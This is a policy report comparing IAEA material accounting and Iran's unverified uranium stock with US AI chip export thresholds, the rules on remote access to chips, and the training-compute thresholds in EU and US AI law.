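The accounting begins before any uranium arrives, when the government gives the IAEA the factory's design, including its layout, the quantities and flows of material it will handle, and its accounting procedures. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the design. The IAEA uses the design to define "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. The invented factory has one such area. Governments once had to declare a new plant only about 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material. The current rule requires them to declare it as soon as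 they decide to build, which gives inspectors years to prepare.

The operator then keeps a ledger of every batch, recording what it is, how much it weighs and how enriched it is. If the factory starts the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 50,000 and ships 40,000 as finished fuel, the ledger should show 20,000 kilograms, the "book inventory". The government reports the changes to the IAEA, which matches each shipment one site reports against the receipt reported by another. If the buyer weighs a drum and finds 95 kilograms where the seller recorded 100, the accounts must show the difference.

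About once a year, the factory takes a physical inventory. Staff clean out the equipment as far as they can, then weigh and list everything. In this example, they find 19,900 kilograms in about 400 drums of 50 kilograms each.

Inspectors arrive during the stocktaking or soon afterwards. They compare the list with the drums and test a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is:

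n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of drums, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of false drums that could hide the loss of a significant quantity. At 4 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is 1,875 kilograms of uranium, or 38 of these drums. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false drum, β is 0.1 and n comes to 24. Testing 24 of the 400 drums is enough because at least 38 would have to be false. With highly enriched uranium, a few containers could hold a significant quantity, so inspectors would have to test a far larger share.

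The tests vary in precision. A handheld detector can measure a drum's gamma rays to show whether the drum contains uranium of roughly the right enrichment. To find a small shortfall, inspectors weigh the drum and send a sample to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. The formula assumes that the test never misses a false drum, so the real chance of detection is somewhat lower when the measurements are imprecise.

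Seals and cameras monitor the material in the months between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them from doing so. Some seals carry unique markings that inspectors check by eye or with a reader, and others contain electronics that log each opening. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again. The break does not prove theft, since a worker may have damaged the seal by accident.

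The last step is to compare the book with the measured stock. The IAEA calls the gap "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For the invented factory, the gap is 10,000 + 50,000 − 40,000 − 19,900, or 100 kilograms. The IAEA expects a uranium fuel factory to close its accounts with a standard error of about 0.3 percent, which is 150 kilograms of the 50,000 that came in, so weighing and sampling errors could easily produce this gap. Inspectors typically treat a gap as significant only beyond two or three standard errors, here 300 or 450 kilograms. The loss of a significant quantity, 1,875 kilograms, would be far above either threshold.

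The same test would be much weaker in a factory ten times as large, where the standard error would be 1,500 kilograms. Accounting at big plants therefore needs support from seals, cameras and more frequent balances. Reactors are easier, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. The count should match the records exactly, and any difference means a mistake in the records or a missing item.

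### Iran: a warning without an inventory

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent and limited its stock of enriched uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran exceeded the cap in 2019, began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April.

Other governments could read each of these steps as a warning, but the early ones were ambiguous. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Enriching uranium slightly above 3.67 percent broke the agreement, but that level was still normal for a power station. Iran also had a civil use for uranium enriched to 20 percent, which its research reactor in Tehran needs. The move to 60 percent was much harder to explain. In a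 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU said that Iran's quantity of highly enriched uranium had no credible civilian justification.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Most of it was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, including 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5 percent, 184.1 kilograms up to 20 percent and 440.9 kilograms up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms.

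*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), by Britain, France and Germany (the E3), described Iran's whole stock as nearly 50 times the 2015 limit and the 60 percent material as more than ten significant quantities. The material enriched up to 5 percent weighed nearly 14 times as much as the 60 percent material and contained slightly more uranium-235, but by the same arithmetic it amounts to about four significant quantities, so judging by weight alone would have misidentified the part of the stock that mattered most.

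These figures are precise because inspectors were working in Iran up to the date the figures cover. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. The IAEA (2025) told its board that, by 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the sites that were not hit in the attacks. On 20 November the board passed a resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

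In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked for access to verify the stock, but Iran did not grant it. New American and Israeli attacks from 28 February stopped inspections again. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June, but the IAEA reported that it could give no information on the size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stock.

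The position was much the same in late 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran had still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access.

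Iran says inspections cannot resume normally while the United States threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to a confidential IAEA document reported by the Associated Press. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit. Its fear of attack is understandable after two bombings in nine months, but the uranium still has to be located.

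The delay is long by the IAEA's own standards. The agency estimates a conversion time of one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium compounds, and inspectors have been unable to verify this stock for some 17 months. In June 2026 the IAEA already called verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", as quoted in The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. Because continuity of knowledge has been lost, inspectors would have to measure the stock again. If the bombing buried or scattered part of it, they might never be able to complete the accounting by the usual methods.

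Iran's newest enrichment plant shows how much material accounting depends on a government's initial declaration. Iran told the IAEA about a plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since February 2021, Iran has not applied the rule that requires governments to declare a plant when they decide to build it. That month it also stopped giving inspectors access to its workshops for enrichment machines, so the IAEA lost track of that equipment more than four years before it lost track of the uranium.

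### The dispute over 20 percent

In June 2024, R. Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that the main threshold between low and high enrichment gives false reassurance. They concluded from open literature that HALEU above about 12 percent could be used in practical weapons without further enrichment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety and security, employs Lyman and publicized the findings.

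The researchers are worried about scale as well as enrichment. Commercial use of HALEU has so far been small, and ordinary reactor fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Many new reactor designs would use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, some by the tonne. The US Energy Department is paying half the cost of two demonstration plants that would use such fuel, including TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. In 2024 the government allocated $2.7 billion to subsidize the production of enriched uranium, including HALEU.

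If such fuel became standard, the researchers warn, countries could acquire it for openly civil purposes and be "only days away from a bomb". That contradicts the IAEA's estimate of 3 to 12 months for all uranium enriched below 20 percent. If the researchers are right, the 20 percent threshold groups two quite different materials together, and inspections timed for conventional reactor fuel would come too late for HALEU.

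The researchers propose keeping fuel for power reactors below 10 to 12 percent enrichment, which they believe would let many designs go ahead at modest cost. If developers continue to use higher levels, the researchers want governments to guard HALEU as strictly as highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Stricter security would be easier to adopt because governments set their own security rules, and the IAEA's recommendations already treat uranium above 10 percent as more sensitive than ordinary fuel. The definition of highly enriched uranium would be harder to change because it is part of the IAEA's model for the additional protocols that countries sign to give inspectors wider access. The significant quantities are only working values, so the IAEA could in principle set a lower one for HALEU without changing the 20 percent threshold.

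Reactor developers have practical reasons to prefer the existing limit. More highly enriched fuel allows smaller reactors and longer periods between refuelings, and a company that has designed its core for 19.75 percent would have to redo much of the work if the limit were lowered. US policy has favored the developers. The Energy Department's 2025 guide to enrichment still gave 19.75 percent as the upper end for advanced reactor fuel, a year after the *Science* paper appeared.

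As with a cutoff for lithium, the technical disagreement is hard to settle in public because experts in weapons laboratories cannot publish what they know. The researchers asked Congress to have the National Nuclear Security Administration commission a new review by experts at the US weapons laboratories, which it runs. The government could then learn whether 20 percent is still a safe limit for civil fuel, though other countries would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

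## US export rules: performance thresholds for AI chips

The US Commerce Department controls advanced AI chips, under entry 3A090, through the same list as enriched lithium. The lithium entry has a single threshold, but since October 2023 the chip entry has had two performance bands with different requirements, which makes it the closest equivalent to enrichment grades in current law. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has revised the chip rules several times since 2022, partly because sellers designed products to fall just below the thresholds and partly because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries.

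### How the rules measure a chip

Most of the chip thresholds use total processing performance (TPP). An exporter takes the chip's highest theoretical speed and multiplies it by the length of the numbers the chip is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip's TPP is its speed, excluding sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result is its TPP. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same.

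Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with the transistor designs of recent manufacturing processes. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of this silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4.

Performance density addresses a weakness of TPP, which is that a chip's TPP can be lowered by making the chip smaller. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, and a buyer could connect four of them to match the speed of the full chip. Each quarter would still have the full chip's performance density of 19.4, just as uranium keeps the same enrichment level when someone divides it into smaller lots.

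### The 2022 threshold and the chips designed to fit it

The first thresholds date from October 2022. According to Converge Digest, the rule added certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the control list and required licenses for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers or chip production. JD Supra reported that the bureau's stated aim was to restrict China's access to items it used to produce advanced military systems.

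A chip needed a license for export to China if its processing performance, calculated in the same way as TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The bureau would normally refuse the license. The transfer rate matters because chips that share a training run must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

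Since a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, a seller could avoid the requirement by offering a chip that failed one of them. Nvidia released the A800 for the Chinese market, with the A100's arithmetic speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Both chips could be sold legally to China and were still useful for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Its engineers had designed their software to reduce the delays from slower connections, but a loss of arithmetic speed would have been much harder to make up for.

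### The two bands of 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, the revision stopped using transfer rate to decide which chips were restricted. The A800 and H800 then needed licenses because each had a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800. The bureau also added performance density as a measure and created a second band for chips somewhat below the main threshold.

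| Type of chip | Threshold | Duty for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center chip, upper band | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with performance density of at least 5.92 | License, normally refused |
| Data-center chip, lower band | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | 25 days' notice, after which the bureau may require a license |
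| Chip not designed or marketed for data centers | TPP of at least 4,800 | 25 days' notice, after which the bureau may require a license |

The table lists the duties as of October 2023. The lower band let the government review a sale without requiring a full license application each time. Its lowest density threshold, 1.6, is about a twelfth of the H100's density, so the band covered data-center chips that were far from the most advanced.

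Gaming cards got lighter treatment because they are mass-market goods, although the fastest ones can also run AI. Whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers is a judgment about its purpose, so two chips with identical measurements could face different requirements. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,285, exceeded the threshold for consumer chips. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090D in China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

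Nvidia also designed a data-center chip, the H20, around the new thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 kept it out of one part of the lower band, which starts at 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 kept it out of the other, which starts at 3.2. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold to let China do AI, she would control it the next day.

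The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which is valuable for running finished models. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license to sell the H20 to China because of its memory and connection speeds. The published thresholds covered neither, so they missed a property the government cared about. The government said in July that it would grant licenses. A chipmaker could therefore comply with the written rule and still lose its market for three months.

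CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, said the October 2023 revision reflected a more sophisticated understanding of how to prevent legal circumvention but left access to cloud computing unresolved. The revision also required licenses for more countries. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that these included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He pointed out that a company can use AI chips remotely, whereas a weapon has to be where its user wants it. A Chinese company could use a data center in Malaysia without any chip entering China.

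### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to address exports to third countries with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the framework aimed to regulate the spread of large clusters and the most advanced models, while balancing maintaining US technological leadership against the risk of misuse by malicious actors.

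The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, exports to the first tier were exempt from licensing, while license applications faced a presumption of approval for the second tier and a presumption of denial for the third, which included China. The first tier contained 18 close partners of the United States, such as Japan and Britain, and the second contained most of the world.

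Each second-tier country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Once a country reached that cap, the bureau would refuse further licenses. A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using its country's allowance. Data-center operators that met security requirements could apply for separate allowances. A large cloud company with worldwide approval could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

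The Diffusion Rule therefore used the TPP of a single chip to help determine whether the chip was controlled, and the combined TPP of many chips to limit how much a country could buy. Uranium safeguards combine enrichment with weight in a similar way, although the IAEA's significant quantities do not limit how much a country may hold.

The volume limits also required better records than chip-by-chip licensing does. An official can check one chip's TPP against a data sheet, but enforcing a national cap means adding up every exporter's shipments over three years.

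The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gave the general compliance date as 15 May. In May the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. By then Donald Trump was president, and the chip industry and countries friendly to the United States had protested. Nvidia had complained that the rule would control technology already available in ordinary gaming computers. The bureau said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau never enforced the caps, so there is no record of whether it could have kept the count or whether buyers would have turned to other suppliers.

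### Licenses for China in 2026

The Trump administration then eased restrictions on some chips for China. The law firm Pillsbury reports that on 8 December 2025 Trump announced sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and the exporter meets certain conditions. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory. The H20's high bandwidth had made it more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

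These figures closely fit the two products that Trump had named. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so an application to export it to China would still face a presumption of denial. The rule kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and created a band above it, so an H200 still needs a license, but the exporter has a realistic chance of getting one.

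The conditions are stricter than for most exports. The exporter has to screen its customers and provide a list of remote users, and an independent laboratory has to test the chips. The total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of the total TPP that the company has shipped to American customers. The bureau kept the presumption of denial for reexports from other countries, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States before they can go to China under the easier policy.

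The laboratory test is the US chip rule most similar to a safeguards sample, because someone other than the seller checks the measured property. The test takes place before the sale, whereas the IAEA samples uranium for as long as a plant holds it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change was needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had lobbied for looser controls. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*, he argued that US companies competing abroad would help counter Chinese rivals.

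The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* takes the opposite view. It argues that H200 sales improve China's ability to develop frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and that the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce. The difference in performance supports the first part of this argument, since an H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20, the chip Nvidia designed to satisfy the previous rule. Huang's argument depends on how much Chinese buyers would slow their purchases of domestic chips if they could get American ones, which is harder to measure.

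### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

Until late 2026 the export rules barely covered renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it needed a license to own there. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licenses to supply advanced chips to companies based in China. This requirement predates the Diffusion Rule and was unaffected by the decision not to enforce that rule.

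The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap between the rules for buying chips and the rules for renting them. The bureau released this interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

A supplier now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, and the access can be direct or indirect. "Knowledge"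 in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The bureau expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and it will review license applications case by case.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, either in a single data center or across "linked" data centers. Linked data centers share resources and balance their workloads over a network so that they work as one. Without the provision on links, an operator could have treated one large computing service as several small ones.

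Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s, or 333 B200s. That is roughly one two-thousandth of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, and less than half the amount the Diffusion Rule would have let a company in a second-tier country buy each year without using the national allowance. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would take more than 50 years to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's.

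DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a data center supplying that cluster to a Chinese company would now need a license. If training were equally efficient on fewer chips, a cluster just below the threshold could do the same work in about five months. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from renting a frontier-scale cluster in one place without a license, but the company could still train a model on the scale of V3, which attracted worldwide attention in early 2025.

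The license requirement also covers later changes in how a data center uses its chips. Suppose an operator in Europe buys chips to serve local banks and two years later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. The operator would need a license before doing so, even if it had not taken part in the original export. Operators that already provided significant computing power to such customers before the rule's publication have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

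The license covers the export or transfer of the chips, and it is required when their end use is rental. This lets the bureau regulate cloud services through its existing authority over goods. The rule also makes claims about whether earlier data-center deals with Chinese customers were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. An operator that relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to object if officials treated a past rental as a violation.

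Congress may provide a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access to AI chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control such access when the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill aims partly to cover some foreign access to computers inside the United States, where rules on chip exports don't apply because the chips are not exported.

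The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They can run on the same chips as other AI work, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, and TPP does not measure use.

### Five more countries and an exemption for American companies

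A separate part of the November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there could end up with someone else. The commerce secretary can add other countries without a new rule, but must first consult the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

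Chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license for the destination, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same chips needs one. If the American company then wanted to rent more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese customer, the control on remote access would apply to it too.

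The exemption favors American cloud companies, but it is also practical, because US officials can more easily obtain records from a US-based company and penalize it. The monthly reports give the government some information about where the chips are. Like Canada's reports on nuclear exports, they show what left the seller but not what remains at each site.

The bureau also warned governments that tolerate evasion. It may impose import restrictions, require new licenses for chips or downgrade a country's status in the US export system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies and people involved. These measures would give a government a reason to police its own data centers even though it has signed no agreement to do so. The IAEA, in contrast, inspects uranium under agreements that the inspected country has accepted.

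Another change affects chip manufacturers. In January 2025, a day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, the bureau issued a rule on the checks companies must make when they manufacture advanced chips for others. A manufacturer may not know a finished chip's TPP, so it must presume that certain advanced designs belong in the upper band unless it has specified grounds for concluding otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer of these grounds available, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. TechSpot reports that this will make it harder for Chinese designers to work with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

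The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that a few parts survive, including the worldwide reach of the controls over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. The country tiers and their caps are gone, but the bureau has kept a short list of countries with extra licensing requirements and a quantity threshold based on total TPP. Unlike the old caps on what whole countries could buy, the new threshold limits what certain customers can rent without a license.

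### The case for tighter and looser controls

The government's main argument for the November rule is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as aligning protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. If the aim is to limit how much computing a Chinese laboratory can use, the chips' location should matter little. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule as an important step after years of Chinese companies exploiting the gap.

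That argument fits poorly with the January decision on the H200. A Chinese company may now get a license to buy H200s and install them at home, where US officials have little chance of checking on them, while a data center in Singapore needs a license to rent the same chips to that company. Both applications receive case-by-case review, so the two policies do not formally contradict each other, but how consistent they are in practice will depend on which licenses the bureau grants.

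The administration was divided over the November rule. The bureau's press release attributes it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although the bureau normally drafts such rules and asks other agencies to comment. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action for months, including on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that built data centers in Southeast Asia and rented capacity to Chinese technology companies. Commerce issued the rule without prior public comment, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

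Opponents of tighter controls worry most about the long run. William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Export Controls* that controlling too much "kneecaps your own industry", even though controlling too little gives an adversary things it should not have. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the October 2023 package as a bet that industry and partner countries would eventually stop resisting, and that time favored the United States even as China tried to replace US technology faster. Three years later, the evidence is mixed. The United States has kept its main performance threshold and extended its controls to rented computing, but pressure from industry and partners helped end the Diffusion Rule before anyone had to comply with its caps, and the government has reopened part of the Chinese market to chips well above the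 threshold.

Much of the current dispute concerns how to count computing power. Several customers can share a data center at once, including subsidiaries of Chinese companies and resellers, and the operator has to work out how much of the computing power goes to companies covered by the rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up computing power across sites. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

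## AI laws that use training-compute thresholds

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York use thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a single model, regardless of which chips performed it. US export rules are instead based on the speed of the chips, however their owners use them. Under the AI laws, the developer calculates the amount of computation, and the EU rules require a first estimate before the main training run begins.

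### Estimating a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two methods. One is the calculation from chips, running time and utilization that Epoch AI also uses. The other starts from the model and its data, and requires no information about hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

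Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split text into. Making a prediction for each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula suits large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

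The Commission applies the formula to several real models without naming them. Its "Model E" has 1.7 billion parameters and learned from 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is nearly four times the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a language model as "general-purpose". The number of parameters alone would be a poor guide to whether a model exceeds this threshold. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below it, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion training tokens. Model C exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, with only 600 million parameters, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

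Under these laws, every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, whereas TPP gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. A developer that switches its H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach a legal threshold in half the time, although the chips' TPP is unchanged.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. An honest estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore describe a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's higher threshold. This margin is much narrower than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its most confident outside estimates.

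Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final "pre-training" run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The EU's AI Act asks for a broader total that includes fine-tuning (further training to improve or specialize the model) and generating synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the developer to count the compute for all 100.

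Developers may leave safety testing, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available synthetic data out of their reported compute totals. They may also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A distilled model can therefore gain abilities from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP while its reported total is a small fraction of that.

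### The US order of 2023

Joe Biden's executive order set the first compute threshold to take effect. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the order had a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Specialized biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so the higher threshold would not have covered them. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits specialized biological tools, because data quality matters more for them and many more developers can afford to build them. The order also had a threshold for computing clusters, which applied to possessing the hardware even if no one trained a model on it.

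The order required companies to tell the government about planned and current training above the thresholds, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harm. It did not require them to run the tests or protect the weights, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. The requirements applied regardless of a company's revenue. The commerce secretary was supposed to update the thresholds regularly, after consulting other senior officials.

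By July 2024, six months before Donald Trump revoked the order, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Outside researchers had estimated that one biological model was trained with more than 10²³.

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's lower threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because the example models below 10²³ were academic and nonprofit research projects, which it did not consider representative of the models the law should cover.

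This threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP may be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation, including a record of the computing resources they used, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

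The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU market. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemptions no longer apply. The Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

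That power matters for models like DeepSeek's V3. If 2,048 H800s ran for two months at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of the EU's higher threshold.

Developers must estimate total training compute before the main run starts, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of first expecting to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute use. A developer that fails to notify may be fined, and the Commission can still classify the model.

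A developer that contests the classification must supply the evidence and comply with the duties in the meantime. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. It will consider whether the model is as capable as the most advanced models at the time and how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer whose model barely passes it in 2026 has a better case than it would have had in 2024.

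Companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

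The Commission can change the lower threshold by revising its guidelines, but changing the higher one requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the AI Act authorizes.

### California and New York

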